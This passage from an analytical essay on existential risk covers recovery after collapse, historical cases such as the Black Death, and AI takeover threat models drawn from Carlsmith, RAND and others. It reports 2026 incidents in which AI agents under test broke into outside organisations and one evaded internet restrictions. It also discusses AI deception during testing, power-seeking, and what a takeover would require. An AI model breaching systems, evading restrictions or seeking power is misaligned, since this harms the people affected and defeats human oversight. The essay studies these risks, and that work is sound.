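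Beckstead thinks such a stall in science would be risky because people could still copy existing weapons, and another catastrophe might kill everyone before science recovered. An authoritarian regime might also take power during the stall and later use advanced technology to make its rule permanent.

He also considers permanent stagnation, in which scientific culture never returns and people never develop technologies such as space settlement. If there were a 10% chance each century that some society would revive science, the chance that none had done so would be 35% after 1,000 years, but only about 0.5% after 5,000. Stagnation would therefore be permanent only if something kept preventing a revival, such as a lack of resources or a worldwide regime that suppressed science, or if humanity died out first.

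A catastrophe could also shift power between states. If it harmed open societies more than authoritarian ones, an authoritarian state might gain the kind of influence the United States had when Beckstead wrote. He fears wars between states would then become more common. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a later programme of that size could be far more destructive. Irreversible technological mistakes, such as building a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims, would also be more likely in a violent world run by less careful people.

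In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives two reasons to expect a worse society after a catastrophe that kills billions of people but leaves survivors. The catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world has more democracy today than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open-minded about morality. He offers little evidence for this change in culture, so it should be treated as a plausible guess.

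### The case that democracy would survive

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, March 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a nuclear war, perhaps resulting from a race to build superintelligent AI, that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. OscarD thinks Beckstead and MacAskill are too confident that the survivors' values and institutions would be worse.

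OscarD first disputes that such a war would mainly destroy democracies. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East would also suffer badly. The places likely to suffer least are far from the targets, export food and have long coastlines, where people can fish and the ocean keeps the air warmer. He names Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. These places are unusually democratic. His list relies partly on answers from AI language models, but Australia and New Zealand also fare relatively well in Xia's crop simulations.

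This seems a good answer for a war that causes nuclear winter in the Northern Hemisphere. It is less convincing for a pandemic or a worldwide loss of industry, which could affect any region. A democracy could also survive the war and fall later. Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people, and they might face years of rationing while millions of refugees tried to reach them. Their governments would have strong reasons to take emergency powers and might not give them up.

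OscarD partly agrees with MacAskill that democracy depends on historical luck. He expects the world after a collapse to be democratic, but probably less so than today. He argues that whether the first communities to rebuild industry are democratic matters more than how many surviving communities are, because the first to rebuild would dominate the others. He cites *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which argues that economies grow best over the long run when political power and economic opportunity are widely shared.

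History gives this argument mixed support. In 1830, when Britain led the world in industry, fewer than one British adult in ten could vote for Parliament. The Soviet Union and South Korea both industrialised rapidly under dictatorships. Free institutions may matter most for inventing new technology, whereas the survivors of a collapse would mainly copy technology already invented. A dictatorship might therefore rebuild first, even if it later fell behind.

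Memory could also help democracy return. OscarD thinks that if rebuilding took decades or centuries, people in places such as Australia would still remember democracy and some would want it back. He is less sure of this if rebuilding took thousands of years.

To estimate how often democracy arises without such a memory, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. He checked the borderline cases himself. Democracy seemed to have begun independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. If each of 30 isolated societies had a 5% chance of inventing some form of democracy, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did. But the other societies might conquer that one or outgrow it. OscarD calls this evidence weak, because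 it is hard to decide which past societies were democratic and which arose independently.

OscarD expects survivors' values to be about as good as those of people today. Ruthless people might do best at first by looting, but he leans towards thinking that communities whose members cooperate would survive better over the following years. Some values would revert towards the historical average, but people would pass on much of what they had learned, including that slavery is wrong. This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, who also worries about impartiality, because a community can cooperate well internally and still enslave its neighbours.

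### Temporary values and permanent rules

David Denkenberger, who worked on the studies of farming and food trade without industry, commented on OscarD's essay in April 2026. He wrote that even if democracy and good values would eventually return, a worldwide totalitarian regime might take hold first and become permanent. Temporarily worse values could also shape artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the AGI might then lock those values in.

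Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, describes how this could work. A dominant power could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and give it control of the police and the army. The government would store copies of the original AGI in several places and use them to check that later versions had kept the same goal. An AGI with that goal would then always enforce the constitution, whereas past rulers had to rely on successors who might disagree with them.

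A regime might not need such technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, then uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Whether its rule becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power declines. If the regime had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, and it would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

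Denkenberger's concern about AGI also depends on timing. If values were worse for one century but people needed three centuries to regain advanced computing, values would recover before anyone could build an AGI. The danger is greater if values worsen while AI laboratories and chip factories are still running, so a war that worsened values but spared industry could, in this respect, do more lasting harm than one that ended industry for centuries.

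### One plague, several outcomes

The Black Death is the best historical test because it killed a large share of the population and we know what happened over the following centuries. It killed about 40% of people across the 274 places in western Europe with estimates. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) surveys the research on its effects. The plague left land, animals and buildings intact, so the surviving workers became scarce and valuable.

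| | Change after the plague | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | The richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 65–70% to about 50% by 1450 | Inequality rose again in the 16th century |
| City populations | Venice and Florence each lost about 60% of their people | The average city had recovered by 1500, but Winchester and Narbonne shrank to insignificance |
| Serfdom in England | About half the population were serfs in 1300, and 35% in 1400 | Only a few thousand serfs remained by 1500 |
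| Serfdom in eastern Europe | Landowners imposed or strengthened it after 1500 | It lasted until the 19th century |

Serfs owed their lord labour or payments and could not freely leave his land. English landowners at first tried to keep wages low and stop workers from leaving, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 limited wages. But each landowner could gain by quietly paying more than his neighbours, and many workers risked a small fine to leave for a better job. Within a few generations, serfdom had largely disappeared in England. In eastern Europe, by contrast, peasants lost freedoms that their ancestors had.

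A scarcity of workers can strengthen or weaken forced labour, because lords gain more from forcing people to work and workers gain more from leaving. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Alexander Wolitzky combined these effects in a model. To illustrate, suppose a worker produces grain worth 15 coins and needs 8 to live. If he has nowhere to go, guarding him might cost the lord 1 coin, leaving a profit of 6. If a nearby town offers him 13 coins, stopping him from leaving might cost 6, so the lord would keep only 1, compared with 2 if he hired the worker for 13. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, so peasants there had fewer places to go.

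Later evidence supports this explanation. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) examined thousands of serf labour contracts from Estonia, where plagues in the 17th and early 18th centuries killed many more people in some places than in others. Lords demanded more forced labour where workers had become scarce, and the effect was stronger where peasants had fewer alternatives.

Other differences between the regions may have mattered. Jedwab and colleagues discuss research suggesting that western kings could pay for armies with taxes and loans, while weaker eastern rulers needed the nobles' military support and let them control the peasants in return. Growing demand for grain in the west also made forced labour more profitable in the east. The plague could have been milder in eastern Europe, as there are no reliable death rates to rule this out. And the new serfdom took hold some 150 years after the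 plague, which leaves time for many other causes.

Some of the plague's effects may have lasted longer than serfdom. According to research on Germany that Jedwab and colleagues cite, areas where the plague killed more people were more likely to move away from forced labour, and in the 19th century they gave less support to conservative politicians. The research also found a weaker link between plague deaths and votes for the Nazi party in 1930 and 1932. It is hard to establish that the plague caused differences so much later, because these areas may have differed in other ways.

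In Egypt, the loss of people damaged the economy. Egyptian farming depended on irrigation systems that took a lot of labour to maintain. With too few workers, the systems fell into disrepair, land flooded and some farmers turned to banditry. Wages in Cairo fell while wages in much of western Europe rose. A modern industrial society resembles Egypt because its power grids and waterworks also need constant maintenance.

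The Black Death supports Beckstead's claim that a catastrophe can change institutions for centuries, but in western Europe the change was for the better. After a modern collapse, engineers and healthy farm workers would be scarce and might bargain for more freedom, as English peasants did. If cities had failed and a few armed groups controlled the food, those workers would have fewer places to go, and eastern Europe would be the closer comparison.

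### What people built after 1945

The Second World War killed 2% to 4% of the world's population, a far smaller share than the catastrophes considered here would, but it led to rapid, deliberate reform. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which later grew into the European Union.

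The victors of the Second World War largely decided what kind of institutions followed. The Soviet Union imposed one-party communist governments on much of eastern Europe, and these lasted until about 1989. The First World War had led to the League of Nations, an institution for keeping the peace, but within twenty years Italy and Germany were dictatorships and another world war had begun. Beckstead points out that the Second World War might have ended less favourably, with serious consequences for social progress.

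West Germany's recovery supports OscarD's point about memory. Konrad Adenauer, its first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. Many other Germans remembered elections, parties and courts from before the dictatorship. But Nazi rule had lasted only twelve years, so the recovery is much weaker evidence about what people would remember after two centuries.

American troops, food and money also supported the new governments of Germany and Japan, whereas the survivors of a global collapse might have no outside help. If Australia survived, it might try to help its neighbours this way, but with far fewer people and resources than the United States had in 1945.

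Some post-war arrangements have proved very hard to change. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto UN Security Council decisions under an agreement the victors made in 1945. All five would have to agree to remove the veto. The West German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. People can entrench good rules as well as bad ones, though a revolution or an invasion could still overturn either.

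### Could a catastrophe lead to improvement?

Beckstead considers several ways a catastrophe might improve the distant future. Survivors might take the event as a warning and prepare for worse dangers. They might abandon harmful features of modern society, such as its damage to the environment or its treatment of animals. If industry fell back further than science and moral understanding did, people might also be wiser when they next faced a dangerous technology.

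He doubts that these benefits would outweigh the harm. He argues that warnings tend to be specific to one kind of danger. People cite the 1918 influenza to support preparing for pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also thinks it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, and that a catastrophe could set back social progress as much as technology.

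MacAskill adds that even a specific warning can fail to make people prepare. He thinks the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19, and in some ways is worse off, because pandemics have become a political issue and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

But people sometimes learn from a disaster or a narrow escape. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following year they set up a direct communications link between their governments and, with Britain, agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. After the Second World War, governments tried to prevent another such war and also set up international bodies for trade, finance and health.

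One reader, Soeren Mindermann, suggested to Beckstead that a catastrophe caused by a failure of cooperation might teach people to cooperate on other problems. Beckstead replied that past wars, many of them caused by such failures, had done little to help countries cooperate on climate change. The reforms after 1945 suggest that Mindermann is right at least some of the time. But they depended on organised governments that could still negotiate and pay for new institutions, so similar reform is more likely after a severe war or pandemic than after a worldwide collapse.

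An estimate of a catastrophe's long-term harm can be noticeably wrong if it leaves out the chance of improvement. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of making the whole future 10% worse, a 10% chance of making it 10% better, and otherwise no lasting effect. The expected loss, given the catastrophe, is then 1%. Counting only the bad outcomes would give 2%. If decline and improvement were equally likely, the expected loss would be zero, even though the catastrophe would often change history.

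### Telling a fading effect from a lasting one

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill sets three conditions for an event other than extinction to matter over the very long run. Its effect must be one that could easily not have happened, must be likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and must change how good we should expect the future to be.

Researchers can't observe an effect for millions of years, but they can use shorter records to check whether the gap between more and less damaged places closes, as in the studies of bombed Japan and Vietnam. If a gap in political freedom halved every 50 years, about a thousandth of it would remain after five centuries. If it stopped closing once populations and incomes had recovered, something other than the original damage would be maintaining it.

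A catastrophe's effect on institutions can last for hundreds of years and still be temporary on the scale of humanity's whole future. Eastern European serfdom outlasted the plague's effect on population by centuries because nobles profited from it and the law favored them, but rulers eventually abolished it, in Russia's case in 1861. A system would be much harder to end if no rival state existed, its rulers did not age, or machines enforced its laws whatever later generations wanted.

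In the first decades after a catastrophe, observers could see whether governments gave up their emergency powers, whether a new leader could change policy, and whether people could move to a country with different rules. If free neighbours took in a harsh regime's refugees and the founder's successors began to relax its laws, the regime would probably be temporary, even if it lasted a century.

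## What would make an AI rebellion permanent?

AI systems that seized power might establish a regime that could outlast any human tyranny, because its rulers would not age and machines would enforce its laws. But a rebellion might also fail, and a failed rebellion would not necessarily change humanity's long-term course.

### How a rebellion could end

A rebellion could end as a contained incident, as a destructive rebellion that people defeat, or as a takeover.

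In a contained incident, people stop the AI system before it does much harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

In a destructive rebellion, AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure or kill large numbers of people before anyone regained control. If people then won, the survivors would face the same problems of food, power and rebuilding as after a war or a long blackout. Carlsmith imagines an AI system with so many back-up copies that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Grids, ports and banks all depend on computers, so winning this way could itself cause a loss of industry.

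A defeated rebellion would probably lead to tighter rules. Carlsmith expects that after a serious incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign treaties or even ban some automated systems worldwide. Nuclear accidents similarly helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Such rules could make the following decades safer, but they could also do lasting harm if governments took emergency control of computing and communications and never gave it up.

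If an AI rebellion ended in a takeover, people might still regain control, but the systems in charge would have a reason to prevent that, and probably the means.

People and AI systems might also end up sharing power, for example if an AI system controlled weapons so destructive that nobody dared to keep fighting it. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would be well placed to get it.

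### Why a takeover is harder to repair

An AI system that sought power would try to keep it, and could change its methods when people changed theirs. The damage from a nuclear war or supply-chain collapse wouldn't resist repair in this way. Soot eventually falls out of the stratosphere, and engineers can replace a ruined electrical transformer without it working against them. Carlsmith makes the same point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

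Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that planned far enough ahead could have reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off, even if it hated no one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, adds that this depends on the system and the limits around it, so a capable AI system would not necessarily seek power.

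Repeated revolts against AI rulers would also help less if the rulers learned from each one. Suppose people revolted ten times, and the rulers learned enough from each failure to halve the next revolt's chance of success, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. The chance that all ten revolts fail would be about 29%, compared with 0.1% if each had a 50% chance of success, and further revolts would barely reduce it.

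In open conflict, AI systems could have other advantages. Carlsmith notes that they could copy themselves, survive biological weapons and perhaps strike without leaving an obvious target for retaliation. People would have advantages too, above all that the world's infrastructure is designed for human use.

### The barriers before a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. Showing that AI could cause great damage isn't enough to establish any of them without also explaining why several barriers would fail.

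| Barrier | What it should achieve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | The system pursues what its designers intended | The stated objective leaves out something important |
| Evaluation | Developers learn what the system can do before others rely on it | Tests cover each part separately, but the danger comes from the combination |
| Containment | Limits on access keep the system's actions from having large effects | Operators grant wide access because it is convenient |
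| Governance | Companies and governments hold back dangerous systems | A company sees the danger but expects its competitors to go ahead |
| Intervention | People notice harmful activity and stop it in time | They stop one component while others keep running |
| Preservation and recovery | Enough people, knowledge and human influence remain | The catastrophe removes one of these for good |

These barriers don't always come into play in this order, and some routes to disaster bypass some of them. For instance, technical alignment would not help if a terrorist used a perfectly obedient AI system.

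If each barrier had an independent 20% chance of failing, all six would fail about once in 16,000 cases. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, since the same institutions and equipment may support several barriers. A 1% chance that one shared weakness disabled all six would make total failure more than 150 times as likely.

They also separate existential outcomes that involve a catastrophe from those that don't:

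chance of an existential outcome = chance of an AI catastrophe × (1 − *Q*) + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe

Here *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints after a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so these numbers are only illustrative. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a *Q* of 80% and a 3% chance of losing control without any catastrophe, the total chance of reaching one of the endpoints is 5%. Raising *Q* to 95% through better preparation would reduce that total only to 3.5%, because food stocks and spare transformers don't help people who lose control while their cities and farms are working normally.

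A claim that an AI rebellion would be permanent also needs an explanation of what would keep stopping people from regaining control, because they might still succeed after failing for fifty years.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the case for an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
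|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
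| Some of these systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises in that report.

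Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth is that they go on to disempower humanity permanently. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and AI systems could do that much damage without coming close to controlling the world. His original figures gave about an 8% chance of that much damage without permanent disempowerment, and a 5.4% chance of both. But if the damage did pass a trillion dollars, the chance of an existential catastrophe was still 38%.

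The total depends heavily on how likely people would be to recover from such a rebellion. Lowering the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 10% would reduce the total to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% would increase the total to about 10%. There has never been a rebellion of this size, so the evidence for any of these figures is indirect. The first two premises are easier to judge. Anyone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 have already shown both to be true could set them to 100%, and Carlsmith's other figures would then give a total of almost 10%.

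Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that most people he talks to about the subject are already worried about it. Splitting an argument into many steps can bias the result downwards, because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. He checked for this with a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he already knew his first answer.

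His estimate also leaves out the dangers that systems outside his definition might seek power and that AI might help a human dictator instead of rebelling. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his argument into smaller claims that researchers can investigate separately. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would let a system behave well only while developers were testing it.

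### Early warnings, including the incidents of 2026

Carlsmith expected weaker AI systems to misbehave first, in ways that people could easily correct. He called such events "warning shots". His examples included lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment and gaining access to resources without permission.

Several events in 2026 fit this description. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how their test was being scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported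 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The incidents show that AI agents can act on outside systems without permission, sometimes in large groups, and that a developer may be slow to notice. But no agent had to keep a power station running or defend a data centre, so the incidents don't show that AI agents could hold power against people trying to take it back.

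OpenAI contained the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks, a small example of the correction that Carlsmith expected. But in September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped the run and paused more of its work.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Developers may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. And some companies or governments might continue despite the warnings, for profit or to stay ahead of a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which was on the agenda of national leaders by the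 late 1960s and remains unsolved.

### What a takeover would need

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. A typical data centre stores enough diesel to run for only a few days without the grid. Chips also wear out. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone within 14 years.

Making new chips takes a large part of modern industry. A chip plant costs billions of dollars and relies on specialised suppliers in many countries. An AI system that destroyed human industry before it could build a replacement would therefore eventually destroy itself. An early rebellion would have a strong reason to spare power stations and the people who run them.

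Intelligence would not remove all of these limits. Carlsmith points out that a system might need physical experiments to develop new technology, and experiments take time. Laboratories and factories are hard to hide. The defenders would have their own AI systems, and the rebelling systems might compete with each other.

An AI system could get physical work done without a robot body by hiring people, deceiving them, promising them wealth or threatening them. Rulers can also stay in power while depending on workers. The landowners of eastern Europe depended on their serfs for food, yet serfdom there lasted for centuries.

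AI rulers would be more vulnerable than those landowners, because the workers at a power station could switch them off. A takeover might therefore remain reversible for years, until robots could mine, build and repair without human help. That period would be shorter if machines already did more of this work when the rebellion began. Carlsmith thinks much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds the systems he describes.

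People may also come to depend on AI systems. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the systems that had rebelled, shutting them down could kill many people. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the authority to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it.

### Could AI systems kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer led a team at RAND, an American organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It then tried to disprove this by looking for such scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and changes to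 the climate. It considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive. The fires would put less material into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, whoever starts it.

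The team considered disease a plausible threat. Vermeer thinks enough people would survive even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity for the species to recover. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, according to the RAND team, but much more potent greenhouse gases could. Someone would have to produce a few hundred million tonnes of them without international monitors stopping it. In a passage quoted by the technology news site The Sociable, the researchers admit that it is unclear what AI would contribute to such a plan.

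Vermeer lists four things that an AI system would need in order to kill everyone:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people after society began to collapse

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these conditions were missing. The last is especially hard to meet because it requires independence from human industry, which an early rebellion would lack.

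Others might argue that AI systems could cause human extinction without aiming for it. Carlsmith mentions that they could also kill people through indifference to the food, water, air and climate people need. People have driven many species extinct without intending to, mostly by taking over their habitat. The RAND team thought that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but it studied three known dangers, not a world that AI systems had spent several centuries rebuilding for their own purposes.

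The study gives good reason to think that killing everyone would be very difficult. It is less reassuring about humanity permanently losing control of its future, because AI systems could stay in power while billions of people were still alive.

### The case that people would keep control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will remain a tool under human control. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable. But capability leads to a loss of control only if it first gives AI power, and they think people can prevent this. Many writers on superintelligent AI doubt it, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right goals.

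Engineers already know many ways to limit what a machine can do. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use these methods because unreliable AI would be bad for business.

They also argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems, so a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They accept that a system might behave well only until it had gained enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look for it by examining a system's internal workings and by using other AI systems.

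Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They also reject using numerical estimates like Carlsmith's to set policy, because there are no similar past events to calculate them from.

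Their argument is strongest for ordinary business use of AI, where companies can introduce a system gradually and withdraw it if it fails. They explicitly leave out military AI, where a rebellion might do the most damage and where secrecy and rivalry could weaken the usual checks. The incidents of 2026 also cast doubt on the assumption that AI gains access to important systems only after proving reliable, because the agents reached real organisations while developers were still testing them.

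The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control would be enough without alignment and that a danger should get low priority because it is speculative. Carlsmith's argument supports the first objection. If a system was waiting for an opportunity to rebel, the controls would have to work every time, even against systems more capable than the controls' designers.

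The two sides also recommend different precautions. Some people want to restrict advanced AI to a few closely guarded organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls this brittle because safety would depend on one point of control, and recommends building defences throughout society instead. Many separate defences would make it harder for one failure to become permanent. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading powerful AI widely also gives more people the chance to release a dangerous system.

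### Losing control without a rebellion

People might lose control of their future permanently even if no AI system ever rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could slowly erode human influence over the systems society depends on, even without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile AI.

A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to listen to its people. If automated companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the fighting, it would have less reason to listen. Companies that let AI systems make their decisions might outcompete the others, which would then have to follow or close. Each decision to hand over control could be reasonable, and many people might grow richer for a time.

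The slow route would not cause the alarm that a rebellion would. There might be no attack to repel and no point at which everyone agreed something had gone wrong. Reversing it could also become harder each year as people lost the skills to do the work themselves.

People can hand over tasks without losing control, though. They delegate most technical decisions today and can still dismiss the experts or change the law. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, delegation becomes a permanent loss only when people have lost their influence over the important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back.

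*Why Do We Need Social Singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption could fail if automation left many people without income or influence, since they might vote for restrictions, strike or riot while they could still disrupt the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to cause serious social problems, including greater inequality and weaker democracy, but think these are unlikely to be existential.

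Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still prevent the loss through research, regulation and international coordination, but that this would take a great deal of effort. The gradual route is harder to test than a rebellion because its early stages would look much like ordinary automation.

### Would a future run by AI systems be worthless?

Carlsmith's last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he gave it a 95% probability. He left 5% for the possibility that AI systems would create a good future after taking control.

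Carlsmith is unconvinced by the hope that very intelligent systems might all discover what is right and then act on it. If programmers built an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would help it lose. It would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, merely because it understood why people value those things. Intelligent people have also committed many atrocities.

Other reasons for hope don't require AI systems to discover moral truths. Agents that deal with others of similar strength may find it useful to cooperate, and some might adopt cooperation as a lasting policy. This would protect people less if they were much weaker than the systems that ruled them. Developers might also manage to make the systems care about some of what people care about. Or the systems might be conscious and have good lives, which would give the future value even if people had no say in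 it. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

If AI systems took over permanently, the loss would depend on what they did with the future. If that future were worth 30% as much as the one people would otherwise have had, the loss would be 70%. It would be close to 100% if the systems filled the future with something of no value, and more than 100% if they filled it with suffering. Someone who expected AI systems to govern more kindly than people have could even expect a gain, although the people killed or subjugated in the takeover would still have suffered a terrible wrong.

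Carlsmith thinks that some AI systems may come to deserve political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be the right choice. He objects to systems that force this decision on people before anyone understands what is at stake.

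## How could one of these catastrophes cause, delay or prevent another?

Nuclear war, supply-chain collapse and an AI rebellion might affect one another. For example, a race to build advanced AI could start a war, which could destroy the factories that make AI chips. A catastrophe that does no permanent damage itself can still change humanity's long-term course if it makes a later one more likely.

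### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of happening. People would eventually repair all the damage, but the war would end cooperation on dangerous technology, raising the chance of a later existential catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The total risk is then 90% × 10% + 10% × 15%, or 10.5%, compared with 10% if the war could not happen. The possibility of war therefore adds half a percentage point, about as much as a separate danger with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone.

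A risk factor matters most when it affects a large risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic will cause extinction at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If a war made that ten times as likely, it would add only 0.09 percentage points. Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two disasters happening together. If two independent events each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so the combination matters only if one makes the other much more likely.

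Toby Ord thinks war between great powers greatly increases other existential risks. If such a war were impossible over the next century, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He guesses that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at one in six, war would account for roughly 1.7 percentage points, far more than asteroids. No data can confirm this guess, but it explains why someone worried about AI might work on preventing wars.

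### A race for AI as a cause of war

Governments might fight over AI if they believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country which expected a rival to gain this dominance would have a reason to attack first, especially if the rival could not credibly promise to hold back.

A simple game can explain why countries might race to develop AI. Two countries each score 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also endangers the winner, because it makes both war and losing control of AI more likely. If those dangers lowered each racing country's score by 1.5 points, for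 example, a country racing alone would score 2.5, less than the 3 it would score if neither raced. A country would then have reason to race only if it expected the other to do so.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, by secretly disrupting its training or attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to strike before a rival succeeds.

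Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at RAND, criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

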